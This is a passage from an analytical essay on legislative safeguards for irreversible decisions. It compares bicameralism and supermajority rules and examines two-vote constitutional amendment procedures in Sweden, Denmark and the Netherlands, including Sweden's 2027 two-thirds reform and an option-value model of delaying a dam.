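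Levmore, quoted by Przeworski, calls bicameralism "more subtle" than an open supermajority requirement, which looks undemocratic. This subtlety is a drawback for an irreversible decision, because the amount of support a bicameral rule demands depends on future election results, so its drafters can't know it in advance as they could with a two-thirds rule.

### Chambers elected alike and chambers elected differently

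Buchanan and Tullock took up the same question in *The Bicameral Legislature*, another chapter of their 1962 book. They saw little reason to have an upper chamber unless it represents the public on a significantly different basis from the lower one. Their concern was small groups that want something badly, such as farmers who would get cheap water from a dam. In a single chamber elected by districts, such a group can win with just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. If both chambers use the same districts, the same quarter of voters can control both.

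Now suppose each upper-chamber district draws its voters evenly from all the lower-chamber districts. The group needs a quarter of the voters to control each chamber. If the two quarters overlap only by chance, they share one sixteenth of the electorate, so the group needs 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16, of all voters (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012, *Towards a theory of bicameralism*). A single chamber would need a seven-eighths rule to require as many voters.

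A seven-eighths rule would also obstruct proposals that most people everywhere support. Two chambers would usually pass them, because a majority spread across the country is a majority in most districts of either kind. This advantage depends on how the constituencies overlap, and Buchanan and Tullock conceded that no country had tried districts as different as those in their example. Przeworski finds the whole defense peculiar. He argues that proportional representation is a simpler remedy if the worry is that a quarter of the voters can elect a majority of the legislature.

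Chambers can also differ because voters chose them at different times. Every seat in the U.S. House is up for election every two years, but only about a third of the Senate is, so a sudden shift in opinion can replace most representatives while leaving most senators in place. In the Netherlands, provincial councils elect the Senate, which must also approve constitutional amendments. Staggered elections are a good defense against brief enthusiasm for a dam, but a much weaker one against a mistaken belief about its safety that lasts six years, long enough for every U.S. Senate seat to come up for election.

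### When the upper chamber adds judgment

Suppose each chamber judges proposals correctly 70 percent of the time, whether the proposal is good or bad, and a proposal needs the approval of both. The benefit of adding an upper chamber then depends on how often it copies the lower chamber's decision.

| Upper chamber | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
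| Judges independently | 9% | 51% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| Always copies | 30% | 30% |

An independent upper chamber lowers the rate of wrongful approval by 21 percentage points and raises the rate of wrongful rejection by the same amount. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the chamber is therefore worth having only when wrongful approval is the worse error. The same condition justifies a higher voting threshold.

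Party discipline can push a legislature toward the last row. If the same leaders instruct their members in both chambers, the upper chamber's vote only repeats the lower chamber's. Chambers controlled by rival parties will disagree more often, but a no vote cast to embarrass the other party is not a second assessment of the dam.

Chambers can make the same mistakes even without party discipline. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, observes that people with the same training share blind spots, and that someone who gives a later opinion may reasonably copy an earlier one to save effort. A legislature can discourage copying by giving the later chamber all the underlying evidence or by withholding the earlier verdict, though withholding it is hardly possible when chambers vote in public. Vermeule also reports a theoretical result that adding less competent people can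 improve a group's decisions if their errors tend to offset those of existing members. This result gives some support to the proposal in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020) for an upper chamber chosen by lot, whose members would not owe their seats to party leaders.

*An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (Rogers 2001) presents a game-theoretic model in which two chambers produce better laws than one even if their preferences are identical, provided they are "acoustically separated," meaning that they deliberate out of each other's hearing. They can then gather information separately and compare conclusions. Separate inquiry may therefore matter more for accuracy than separate constituencies, and a party largely gives up separate inquiry if its members from both chambers meet every week to agree a line.

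Expecting a review can make the lower chamber more careful or less. Vermeule cites medical studies suggesting that doctors are more diligent when they know a colleague will check their diagnosis, but he warns that they may also become sloppy. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review*, written by a former head of department, describes administrative proposals that still contained glaring errors after a series of people had approved them, because everyone assumed somebody else would read them properly. In the example above, if each chamber relied on the other and approved 55 percent of bad proposals instead of 30, the two together would approve about 30 percent, the same share as one careful chamber.

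How closely a second chamber scrutinizes bills depends partly on its members' time and staff. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2024) found that second chambers in American states approve a smaller share of the other chamber's bills in professional legislatures, where members have the resources to evaluate them. The lower approval rate suggests real scrutiny, but it doesn't establish that the rejected bills were worse.

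### Riker's case against supermajorities

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1992 that bicameralism restrains majorities better than a supermajority rule does, because it is more selective. A supermajority rule obstructs every proposal equally. Riker wanted to delay decisions only where no stable majority exists and the result depends on the order of the votes, and to let a coherent majority prevail.

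The three equal factions from the discussion of voting cycles, which rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, show how this can work. In this example, the members are divided into two chambers of 99. The A-B-C faction has 60 seats in the lower chamber, and the B-C-A faction has 60 in the upper. If the law is A, the lower chamber will refuse to change it. If the law is B, the upper chamber will refuse. If the law is C, both chambers will vote to replace it with B, which the upper chamber will then refuse to change.

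This works only because the factions are distributed unevenly. If each had a third of the seats in both chambers, the cycle would continue. Stability also has a drawback. In *Bicameralism*, Testa draws on later theoretical work to point out that two chambers may be stuck with an existing policy when a single chamber could have agreed on a better one.

A single yes-or-no decision about a dam can't produce a voting cycle, and the selectivity Riker describes becomes a weakness. A party with narrow majorities in both chambers can authorize the dam by two votes of 51 to 49. Someone who wants more than a bare majority, because they think wrongly approving a dam is worse than wrongly rejecting one, would therefore need to raise the threshold within each chamber.

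### Vetoes, lobbies and blame

A chamber that represents few people can have the same veto as one that represents many. The 26 least populous American states contain under a fifth of the population and elect 52 of the 100 senators. If such a chamber wrongly vetoes the flooding of a valley, that may be the safer error. But it can also veto bills to prohibit dams or to withdraw a permit both chambers granted earlier, and so keep a dangerous project legal. Schwartzberg criticizes supermajorities for protecting the status quo, whether good or bad. Przeworski's main complaint about bicameralism is the same, and he adds that property owners benefit most. He would prefer explicit rules about which issues need which majority.

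Small states may gain less from an upper chamber than they expect. *Bargaining and Bicameralism* models legislators who care more about their own constituencies than about their state as a whole, and finds that an upper chamber can leave small states worse off. Testa reports that smaller units get more federal money per person, but a substantial part of the difference comes from economies of scale, since a small state still needs a full set of public services.

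The effect of a second chamber on lobbying depends on whether the lobby wants to pass a law or stop one. In a model by Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson that Testa describes, a lobby seeking a new law has to pay enough legislators in both chambers, which makes the law more expensive to buy. By the same logic, a lobby that wants to stop a law can concentrate on one chamber. In Testa's own research, lobbies may find it easier to obtain financial favors when the chambers are ideologically far apart. Long procedures can also help lobbies, because legislators who are running out of time are less able to resist.

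Having two chambers may also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. If a dam fails, for example, each chamber can say that it trusted the other's inquiry. An opponent of the proposed United States Constitution, writing as Centinel, objected to two chambers because they obscure blame. His argument appears in Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism*.

### Evidence on policy change

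The most direct comparison of countries, *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig, 2023), measured yearly changes in the generosity of unemployment, sickness and pension benefits in 22 countries. The average change was about a fifth smaller in countries with medium or strong bicameralism than in those with a single or dominant chamber. The study also tracked public opinion in 15 of the countries. When the typical voter moved to the left, benefits gradually became more generous in countries with a single or dominant chamber but hardly changed under medium or strong bicameralism.

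Equal powers between the chambers seemed to matter most. Ezrow and colleagues found no clear effect from differences in how the chambers were selected or in their party composition. Belgium provided a further test, because a reform that took effect in 1995 stripped its Senate of many powers. Benefits there began to follow public opinion after the reform, and no similar change appeared in a "synthetic Belgium" built from the combined data of comparable countries.

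The Belgian test uses 33 yearly observations, from a period when Belgium was also moving powers to its regions. The opinion data record where people place themselves between left and right, not what they think about benefits. Like Knight's work on state taxes, the study covers policies that governments can correct later and does not count mistakes, which limits its relevance to irreversible decisions.

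Two chambers may slow change without reducing the number of laws. Rogers (2003), in *The Impact of Bicameralism on Legislative Production*, points out that a second chamber can start bills as well as reject them, so it could raise or lower the total. He seriously doubts the usual view that a second chamber reduces the number of laws, based on data from four American states that changed their number of chambers, but he calls this evidence "very rudimentary."

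*Voting in the Bicameral Congress* (Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh, 2012) is the only one of these studies that tries to estimate how often legislators make mistakes. It follows bills that the House passed between 1991 and 2006. More than a third never got a final vote in the Senate, but the Senate approved nearly all of those it voted on in unamended form. Bills with large House majorities did better in the Senate. In the researchers' model, senators treat a large majority as a sign of quality, and on average approve a House bill only if about four fifths of representatives supported it. The researchers estimate that Congress is about twice as likely to reject a good bill as to pass a bad one.

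That is the better direction of error for an irreversible decision. But the model estimates the quality of bills from the votes, since nobody observed it directly. A bill with wide support in the House is also more likely to get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, which could produce some of the same pattern without anyone learning about quality.

### Overruling a chamber

Some upper chambers cannot block a bill. Przeworski counted two-chamber legislatures year by year since 1788 and found that in about a fifth of cases one chamber could only delay a bill or ask for reconsideration.

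Some constitutions settle disagreements between the chambers with a joint sitting, in which all members vote as one body. In the example of two chambers of 100, this raises the blocking minority from 50 to 100 and removes the extra protection. When the chambers differ in size, the larger one has the advantage. India's lower house has more than twice as many members as its upper house, and in 2002 the government used a joint sitting to pass an anti-terrorism law that the upper house had rejected. India does not allow joint sittings for constitutional amendments. Australia allows one only after an election for both chambers has failed to end the deadlock, and has held one, in 1974.

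Britain lets the elected House of Commons overrule the House of Lords by repeating its vote. Under the Parliament Act 1911, the Commons could enact most bills without the Lords' consent by passing them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced this to two sessions and about one year. The Lords can delay for only a month a money bill, which deals only with matters such as taxes and public spending. The Commons has rarely needed these powers and last used them in 2004 to ban hunting with dogs.

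The Parliament Acts do not apply to a bill that would extend the life of Parliament beyond five years, so the Lords can still veto one. Without this exception, a Commons majority could postpone the election at which voters could remove it. The Commons might try to avoid the exception by using the Acts first to repeal it and then to postpone the election. In a 2005 challenge to the hunting ban, several of Britain's most senior judges said that the Commons could not do this, although the case did not depend on the point. No comparable exception covers a bill to permit an ordinary but irreversible project, such as a dam that would destroy a species' only habitat, so the Commons could pass it over the Lords' objections after about a year.

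## How Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands vote twice across an election

To amend the constitution in Sweden, Denmark or the Netherlands, parliament must pass the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. The three countries differ on how large the second majority must be and on whether voters also decide the amendment in a referendum. Britain's House of Commons can also overrule the Lords by passing a bill twice, but usually the same members vote both times.

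### Sweden: two votes by simple majority

Four fundamental laws make up the Swedish constitution. The most important of them, *The Instrument of Government* (2024), sets out how the Riksdag amends all four:

1. The proposal reaches the full Riksdag at least nine months before a general election.
2. The Riksdag votes for the first time. A proposal that passes is "held in abeyance" and has no legal force yet.
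3. Voters elect a new Riksdag.
4. The new Riksdag votes on the same text. According to the official guide that the Riksdag (2026) published before the last election, it can only adopt or reject the proposal.

Until April 2027, neither vote needs a special majority. *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, a 2025 report by the Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution, confirms that both votes follow the ordinary rule, which requires more than half of those voting. A minority of the members can therefore amend the constitution if enough others are absent. Members can also approve an amendment by acclamation, without a count.

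The nine-month period runs from the day the proposal arrives until election day. It guarantees time for scrutiny in parliament but sets no minimum gap between the first vote and the election, so the Riksdag could hold that vote a few weeks before the election. The Committee on the Constitution can waive the nine months if five sixths of its 17 members agree, which means a waiver needs 15 votes and any three members can block it.

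The Riksdag may not hold two conflicting proposals in abeyance at once. It must reject the earlier one to adopt the later one. Without this rule, a divided parliament could send contradictory amendments through the same election and leave the next parliament to choose between them.

A large majority can make the election unnecessary for changes to one law, the Riksdag Act, which governs parliament's procedure and ranks between the constitution and ordinary law. The Riksdag can change the act's main provisions by voting twice, with an election in between, or in a single vote if three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members agree.

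### A referendum that can only reject

A minority in the Riksdag can demand a referendum on a pending amendment. At least a tenth of the members (35) must propose it within fifteen days of the first vote, and at least a third (117) must then vote for it. The referendum takes place on the same day as the general election.

The amendment is rejected only if a majority of those voting in the referendum vote against it and the no votes exceed half of the valid votes in the general election. For example, if 6 million people cast valid votes in the election and 5 million vote in the referendum, 2.9 million no votes would be 58 percent of the referendum vote but less than half of 6 million. The amendment would survive, and the new Riksdag would vote on it as usual.

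The result therefore binds the Riksdag only if enough voters reject the amendment. If voters approve it, by any margin, the new members can still reject it. This suits a rule that treats wrongly approving an amendment as worse than wrongly rejecting one, although the second test makes rejection by referendum hard unless nearly everyone who votes in the election also votes in the referendum. Sweden has not yet held such a referendum.

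### The two-thirds reform

In February 2020 the government asked an all-party committee to examine how Sweden amends its constitution. The committee reported in March 2023. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) notes that every party in the Riksdag backed the committee's proposals, with no dissenting opinions. The government turned the proposals into a bill in April 2025, and the new rules take effect on April 1, 2027.

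| | Until April 2027 | From April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | More than half of those voting | More than half of all members (175) |
| Second vote | More than half of those voting | Two thirds of all members (233) |
| Proposal reaches the Riksdag | Nine months before the election | Ten months before the election |
| Latest date for the first vote | None | Four months before the election |

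Five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution can still waive either time limit.

According to the committee's report, the government thought the old procedure had worked well because the parties had almost always sought broad majorities for amendments, even though the law did not require them. It worried that opinion might one day turn against democracy and the rule of law, as it had in other European countries, where majorities often rewrote constitutions suddenly and in the name of the popular will. The reform makes the custom of seeking broad majorities a legal requirement while the parties that follow it still have enough votes to do so.

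A member of the Moderate Party, which led the government, had suggested looking into a clause that would make some provisions unamendable. The government rejected an idea of this kind on the grounds that a text nobody can adapt goes out of date. In the debate on October 1, 2025, the Social Democrat Hans Ekström gave the example of Sweden's 1809 constitution, which stated that the king alone governed the realm. Politicians ended up working around it (Riksdag 2025). An amendment rule that is too strict may thus preserve a constitution's wording while political practice departs from it.

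### The Sweden Democrats' objections

The Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party whose support kept the government in office, had backed the reform in the inquiry. In May 2025 they turned against the change to the amendment procedure but still welcomed the bill's stronger protection for the courts.

Their speaker in the debate, Martin Westmont, argued that the rule would give a third of the members a veto over the majority whatever the election result. He said that two votes with an election between them already allowed for reflection and public influence, and that a further requirement would make the system too rigid. In its written reservation, the party added that a fairly small minority could block urgent or purely technical changes. It proposed keeping the two-thirds requirement for the provisions most central to democracy and leaving the rest to a simple majority.

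Ekström replied that a third of parliament is not a small minority. The party's second point had better support. Ruotsi reports that several bodies consulted on the reform, and an expert attached to the inquiry, also wanted stricter rules only for the more important provisions. The government answered that the fundamental laws work as a connected whole, so it is hard to say which parts matter most, and that ranking them might have unforeseen effects when courts test ordinary laws against them. This answer is reasonable for a constitution, where a technical-looking change to an election rule may do great harm. It is less persuasive for decisions that people can sort by their consequences, since a dam that would flood a species' only habitat is easy to tell from a change to a land registry's opening hours.

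Westmont also gave examples of reforms that the new rule could make impossible, including one to revoke citizenship obtained on false grounds. The Riksdag adopted the citizenship amendment in November 2026. The two parties that objected to it in committee, the Left and the Greens, held at most 71 seats between them, short of the 117 needed to block it under the new rule. With the Social Democrats, they would have had enough.

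### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The Riksdag approved the reform for the first time on October 1, 2025, by 236 votes to 64, with 49 members absent. That was three more than the 233 votes the reform would require, although this threshold did not yet apply.

On October 15, one day before the deadline, 38 Sweden Democrats requested a referendum. The request needed 117 votes, but the Riksdag rejected it on October 21, with 70 members in favor, 257 against and 22 absent. The general election followed in September 2026.

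The second vote came on November 4, 2026. The total was 284 to 61, according to *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026), so 81 percent of all members supported the reform. The official record, the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), lists 99 yes votes from the Social Democrats, 70 from the Moderates, 30 from the Left, 25 from the Centre Party and 19 from the Christian Democrats. All 61 Sweden Democrats who were present voted no.

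Under the new rule, 117 members, a third of the Riksdag, will be able to block an amendment at the second vote. The same number can already demand a referendum after the first vote, but they cannot block the amendment themselves. Because the second vote follows an election, opponents who held a third of the seats at the first vote may no longer do so at the second. No party in the present Riksdag has 117 seats. The Social Democrats hold 99, and the Moderates and the Sweden Democrats together hold 132.

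Absences will matter more than before. Swedish parties usually pair their absent members so that absences don't change the result, but pairing can't help a measure that needs a fixed number of yes votes. If 49 members were absent from a second vote, the same number as in October 2025, the required 233 votes would be 78 percent of those present. Only four members were absent in November 2026.

The reform will also apply to its own repeal, so returning to simple majorities after April 2027 will require the support of two thirds of all members at the second vote.

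### Why the delay varies

The two votes on the reform were 399 days apart. The votes on another amendment were 175 days apart. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) dates them to May 20 and November 11, 2026. That amendment gives constitutional protection to the right to abortion, allows the state to revoke some people's citizenship and lets it restrict associations engaged in serious crime.

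| | Amendment procedure and courts | Abortion, citizenship and association |
|---|---|---|
| First vote to election | 347 days | 116 days |
| Election to second vote | 52 days | 59 days |
| Total | 399 days | 175 days |

Nearly all of the difference falls in the months before the election, when voters could learn what the Riksdag had approved and decide how to respond. The election was on September 13, so a four-month limit would have required a first vote by May 13. The vote on abortion, citizenship and association came a week after that. If the new time limits had been in force, the proposal would have needed a waiver from the Committee on the Constitution or would have had to wait until after another election.

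Two other amendments waited much longer. On the same day as the two-thirds reform, the Riksdag gave final approval to one on dismissing the parliamentary ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public authorities, and one on hate speech. Their first votes were in June 2023 and May 2024 respectively (Karpmyr 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*), about 41 and 30 months earlier.

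The length of the delay thus depends on the electoral calendar and has little to do with how dangerous or complicated the proposal is. Elections normally come every four years, so a sponsor who wants a short wait can aim for a first vote in the last spring before one. The four-month limit restricts this tactic but doesn't prevent it. A legislature that needed two years of safety tests on a dam before its second vote would have to require them separately, because an election might come long before the results.

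### Identical wording and packages

Requiring the same text twice stops a parliament from showing voters a mild proposal and passing a harsher one after the election. It also means that members who dislike one part of a package must accept or reject the whole. Before the first vote in 2025, Ruotsi pointed out that the Riksdag could still divide the reform into two decisions, one on amendments and one on courts, but that a new Riksdag would have to accept or reject whatever its predecessor had approved. The Riksdag did not divide the reform. In October 2025 the Sweden Democrats could propose rejecting only the parts they opposed, but a year later they had to vote against the court reforms as well to reject those parts.

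The Left and the Greens had a similar problem with the abortion amendment, because members could not adopt the right to abortion without also adopting the citizenship provision. The two parties object that the power to revoke citizenship goes too far, according to the Riksdag's notice about the committee's decision, *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026).

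Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that every amendment that came up for a second vote on November 11 passed, including one that gives the government more power in peacetime crises and that critics feared could invite abuse. A second approval is some evidence that support lasted through an election, but it is weak evidence that members wanted each provision in a package. A sponsor can use a popular right to get an unpopular permission passed with it. A rule for irreversible authorizations would therefore do better to limit each vote to one decision.

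### Denmark: two parliaments and a referendum

Denmark makes a referendum compulsory. Section 88 of its constitution, adopted in 1953, has five steps:

1. The Folketing, a single chamber of 179 members, passes the amendment by simple majority.
2. The government decides whether to proceed. If it does, voters elect a new Folketing.
3. The new Folketing passes the amendment without changing it, again by simple majority.
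4. Voters decide in a referendum within six months. The amendment needs a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 percent of the whole electorate.
5. The monarch gives assent, which is a formality.

Neither parliamentary vote needs a supermajority, although Denmark requires five sixths of the Folketing for some transfers of sovereignty. The harder requirement is that 40 percent of all eligible voters vote yes. Because this counts people who stay at home, it works as a supermajority requirement when turnout is below 80 percent, and the share of yes votes needed is then 40 divided by the turnout percentage. The next table compares this rule with the 45 percent requirement in Denmark's previous constitution, ignoring blank and spoiled ballots.

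| Turnout | Yes votes needed, 45% rule | Yes votes needed, 40% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 70% | 64% | 57% |
| 80% | 56% | just over 50% |

An amendment failed under the older requirement in 1939. Both chambers had agreed to abolish the upper chamber, the Landsting, and more than nine in ten voters supported the change, but fewer than half of the electorate voted. A broader reform that also abolished the Landsting passed in a 1953 referendum because turnout was higher, even though the majority was much smaller.

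| Referendum | Turnout | Yes, share of valid votes | Yes, share of electorate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | 48.9% | 91.9% | 44.5% | Failed |
| May 1953 | 59.1% | 78.8% | 45.8% | Passed |

Denmark's 1939 amendment fell short of the required share of the electorate by half a percentage point, and the 1953 amendment exceeded it by less than one. The 1939 amendment would have passed under today's 40 percent rule. The public was probably no more convinced in 1953, when one voter in five said no. The 1953 package also let women inherit the throne, and many accounts credit that change with bringing people to the polls. A popular addition can help a package meet a turnout threshold as well as pass parliament.

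The Danish rule counts only yes votes toward the 40 percent, so opponents can vote no without helping the measure pass. Under some turnout rules, they do better to stay home, because any vote helps the referendum reach the minimum turnout. But people who abstain because they have no opinion still make the Danish threshold harder to reach, so it's unclear from a failed referendum whether voters opposed the measure or ignored it.

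Denmark did not amend the constitution itself in the seventy years after 1953, partly because of the second step. A government that proceeds with an amendment has to face the voters, so it has a strong reason to wait for the next regular election, and it can also drop the amendment. Denmark did use Section 88 to change the Act of Succession, which has constitutional status, so that a monarch's eldest child inherits the throne regardless of sex. The Folketing passed that change in 2006 and again in 2009, after the 2007 election. The proposal had little organized opposition, but the process took three years and needed another election to attract voters, so the government held the referendum on the same day as the European Parliament election. Turnout was 58 percent, and about 85 percent of the valid votes were in favor.

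### The Netherlands: two thirds of both chambers

Article 137 of the Dutch constitution raises the threshold after the election, as Sweden's rules will from 2027, but applies the higher threshold in two chambers. At first reading, a simple majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate is enough to pass an act declaring that parliament will consider the amendment. After an election to the House, each chamber must approve the amendment at second reading by two thirds of the votes cast. There is no referendum.

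If all 150 Dutch representatives and 75 senators vote, the amendment needs 100 votes in the House and 50 in the Senate. Either 51 representatives or 26 senators can block it, and 26 senators are less than 12 percent of the two chambers' combined membership. Under Sweden's new rule, blocking an amendment will take a third of the whole parliament.

The Dutch election also renews only one of the two chambers that vote. Provincial councils elect the Senate on a separate four-year cycle. Both chambers used to be dissolved after the first reading, but a 1995 amendment ended this for the Senate. The same senators can now vote at both readings, the first requiring a simple majority and the second two-thirds.

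This happened in 1999 with a proposal for a binding referendum through which voters could overturn acts of parliament. The Senate had approved it at first reading before the 1998 election. At second reading, on the night of May 18, 49 senators voted for it and 26 against, one vote short of two thirds. Hans Wiegel, a former leader of the liberal VVD, defied his party to cast the deciding vote. The government resigned the next day but stayed in office after the coalition parties reconciled. The intervening election had not affected the Senate's membership.

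In March 2005 the Senate rejected another proposal at second reading. It would have removed from the constitution the rule that the government appoints mayors, so that an ordinary law could introduce a different method. Labour senators led by Ed van Thijn voted against it. Their party did not object in principle to removing the rule, but it disliked the government's plan to introduce direct elections afterward. The minister responsible, Thom de Graaf, resigned. Parliament removed the rule in 2018, after a new proposal passed both readings.

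The House rejected new versions of the referendum proposal at second reading in 2004 and 2022, each after both chambers had approved it at first reading. In both cases an election had produced a new House between the readings, but the threshold had also risen, so the defeats don't show that voters had changed their minds. A proposal with 55 percent support both before and after an election can pass at first reading and fail at second.

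The Dutch rules are more flexible about packages than the Swedish ones. The House can split an amendment into separate bills, by simple majority at first reading and by two thirds at second reading. Splitting lets members vote for one part and against another, even after the election.

A second reading can also fail to happen. A Dutch proposal to let courts test acts of parliament against constitutional rights had passed its first reading by early 2009. The House left it undecided through the elections of 2010, 2012 and 2017, and in 2018 treated it as having lapsed. By then members could hardly claim a mandate from the 2010 election to decide it. Since 2023, Article 137 of the constitution has required the House elected after a proposal's first reading to deal with it, or it lapses.

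### Safeguard or paralysis

Critics of the Dutch rule object mainly to the Senate's position. In 2018 a state commission chaired by the politician Johan Remkes recommended that both chambers meet as one body for the second reading and decide by two thirds. Blocking a proposal would then take 76 of the 225 members, from either chamber. The House had already passed the 1999 proposal by two thirds, which meant at least 100 votes if every member voted. With the 49 votes in the Senate, the total would have been at least 149, so one House vote above the minimum would have made up for Wiegel's. The commission wanted to keep the election and the two-thirds majority, which suggests that it saw them as a worthwhile safeguard and the separate veto of a third of the Senate as the obstacle.

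Defenders can point out that the Netherlands has still amended its constitution under this procedure. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 added a right to a fair trial and prohibited discrimination on grounds of disability or sexual orientation. The proposals that failed would have changed how power is divided, and on such questions a narrow majority has the most to gain from acting alone. But the same rule applies to reforms meant to give voters more influence, such as the referendum proposals, which a third of one chamber could stop.

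Scholars also disagree about how much the formal rule explains. The political scientists Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argued in 2015 that a country's "amendment culture," its shared expectations about how often and how readily to change the constitution, predicts amendment better than the strictness of the procedure. Sweden fits their argument well. Its parties sought broad majorities for decades when the law required only simple ones, and they still had seven amendments waiting at the 2026 election. Denmark's parliamentary thresholds are just as low, yet it has left its constitution alone. Its referendum requirement may explain some of that difference, and so may a habit of not attempting amendments. Three countries are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

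Some of the blocked changes later passed. The Dutch mayoral proposal failed in 2005 but succeeded in 2018, and Denmark abolished its upper chamber fourteen years after first trying. However, nobody has shown that the amendments that failed were worse than those that passed.

The final table compares the three procedures, using the Swedish rules that take effect in April 2027. The Dutch and Danish blocking figures for parliament assume that every member votes.

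| | Sweden | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | More than half of all members | More than half of those voting | More than half of those voting, in each chamber |
| Second vote | Two thirds of all members | More than half of those voting | Two thirds of those voting, in each chamber |
| Shortest possible delay between votes | A little over four months, or less with a committee waiver | No fixed minimum beyond the time needed for an election | No fixed minimum beyond the time needed for an election |
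| Role of voters | Elect the new Riksdag; may reject the amendment in a referendum if a third of members demand one | Elect the new Folketing, then must approve the amendment in a referendum | Elect the new House but not the Senate |
| Who can block at or after the second vote | 117 of 349 members | 90 of 179 members, a majority of referendum voters, or low turnout | 51 of 150 representatives or 26 of 75 senators |

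## What delay and an intervening election add

The Swedish, Danish and Dutch procedures combine a second vote with a wait and an election, which makes it hard to tell what each part contributes. The politicians who wrote Finland's constitution between 1917 and 1919 gave a separate reason for each. Anckar (1988), in *Evading Constitutional Inertia*, reports that they wanted to avoid sudden changes, allow careful consideration, and make it possible to appeal to the people. A delay alone can let passions cool and let members learn more about a proposal, but voters can replace the members only if there is an election.

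These purposes call for waits of different lengths. Anger after a disaster may fade in a few months. A study of how a dam would affect a river's fish may take several breeding seasons. The wait for an election depends on the electoral calendar.

### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be better to postpone an irreversible project even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Building now gives up the chance to act on what people learn later, and economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value". The argument applies even to someone who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average result.

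Suppose that a dam has a 90 percent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 10 percent chance of destroying a fishery, for a net loss of 500. Approving it today has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

A legislature that had to choose now or never should therefore build. But suppose it can wait one period and then learn whether the fishery would survive. It will build only if the fishery would survive, so it gains 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses nothing. Waiting is worth 90, or 81 after a 10 percent discount for the delay, which is about twice the 40 from building at once. If the legislature waits and learns nothing, it faces the same choice a period later, and building is then worth only 36 after the discount.

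Studies don't have to be certain to succeed. If they reveal the truth with probability *s* and otherwise reveal nothing, waiting is worth 36 + 45*s*, which exceeds 40 when *s* is above about 9 percent.

The case for waiting weakens if somebody else can act in the meantime. Let *r* be the probability that a neighboring country dams the same river first, which would leave the legislature's own country with an expected value of −20. If the studies are sure to reveal the truth, waiting is worth

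(1 − *r*) × 81 + *r* × (−20) = 81 − 101*r*.

This is more than 40 only if *r* is below 41/101, or about 0.41. The next table gives the limit when the studies are less reliable.

| Chance that the studies reveal the truth | Value of waiting with no rival | Waiting is better if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 58.5 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 47.25 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 36 | Never better |

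People who agree about a project's dangers may therefore still disagree about delaying it, because they differ over how much anyone would learn by waiting or how likely a rival is to go ahead. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the other.

The calculation also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Engineers can count fish without a dam, but they may have to build one to find out how fast silt collects behind it. In that case they would learn little from a complete halt and more from a small test dam that they could remove. The legislature would also have to subtract from the 81 any harm caused by the delay, such as a flood.

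Finally, the members must be willing to act on what they learn. If party leaders have promised a yes vote whatever the studies find, the delay is worth 36 and the legislature would do better to build at once. A waiting period for an irreversible decision is most useful when the law also names someone to do the studies and requires them to publish the results before the second vote.

### Delay without an election

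Italy requires each chamber to pass a constitutional amendment twice, at least three months apart. The second vote requires a majority of all the chamber's members. If that vote falls short of two thirds in either chamber, a fifth of either chamber's members, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand a referendum.

When one parliament votes twice on a text, the same people normally vote both times. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a 2025 chapter by the political scientist George Tsebelis, leaves such repeated votes out of its discussion because nearly the same majority can usually pass the text again.

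Members who change their votes after a delay may have learned nothing new about the proposal. In Italy, the interval between votes gave two parties time to make a deal. The Democratic Party voted in the first half of 2019 against an amendment to cut the number of members of parliament by about a third. In September it formed a government with the Five Star Movement, the amendment's main sponsor. In October its deputies voted for the amendment, which the Chamber of Deputies passed by 553 votes to 14.

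In Sweden, when an ordinary bill would limit certain rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression, ten members of the Riksdag can ask it to hold the bill for at least twelve months. The Riksdag can refuse and pass the bill at once only if five-sixths of those voting agree. A little over a sixth of those voting can therefore impose a year's wait, after which a simple majority can pass the bill.

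In March 2011 the Left, the Greens and the Sweden Democrats used this power against a bill that carried out a European Union directive by requiring phone and internet companies to store data on their customers' communications. A year later the Riksdag passed it by 233 votes to 41. The EU's Court of Justice fined Sweden 3 million euros for adopting the law late, and then in April 2014 it struck down the directive for violating privacy. The opponents had been right about the legal problem, but the judgment came two years after their delay ran out, too late for legislators to learn from it before they voted.

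The cooling effect of delay is harder to observe. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, President François Hollande proposed a constitutional amendment to strip convicted terrorists of French citizenship if they held another nationality. Polls found overwhelming support. By the end of March 2016 the two chambers had passed different versions, and Hollande abandoned the idea. France has no fixed waiting period, and the delay came from the need for both chambers to agree. Anger may have faded during those months, but critics also spent them arguing that the measure would deter few terrorists and would divide citizens into two classes, so it is unclear whether members calmed down or were persuaded by the critics.

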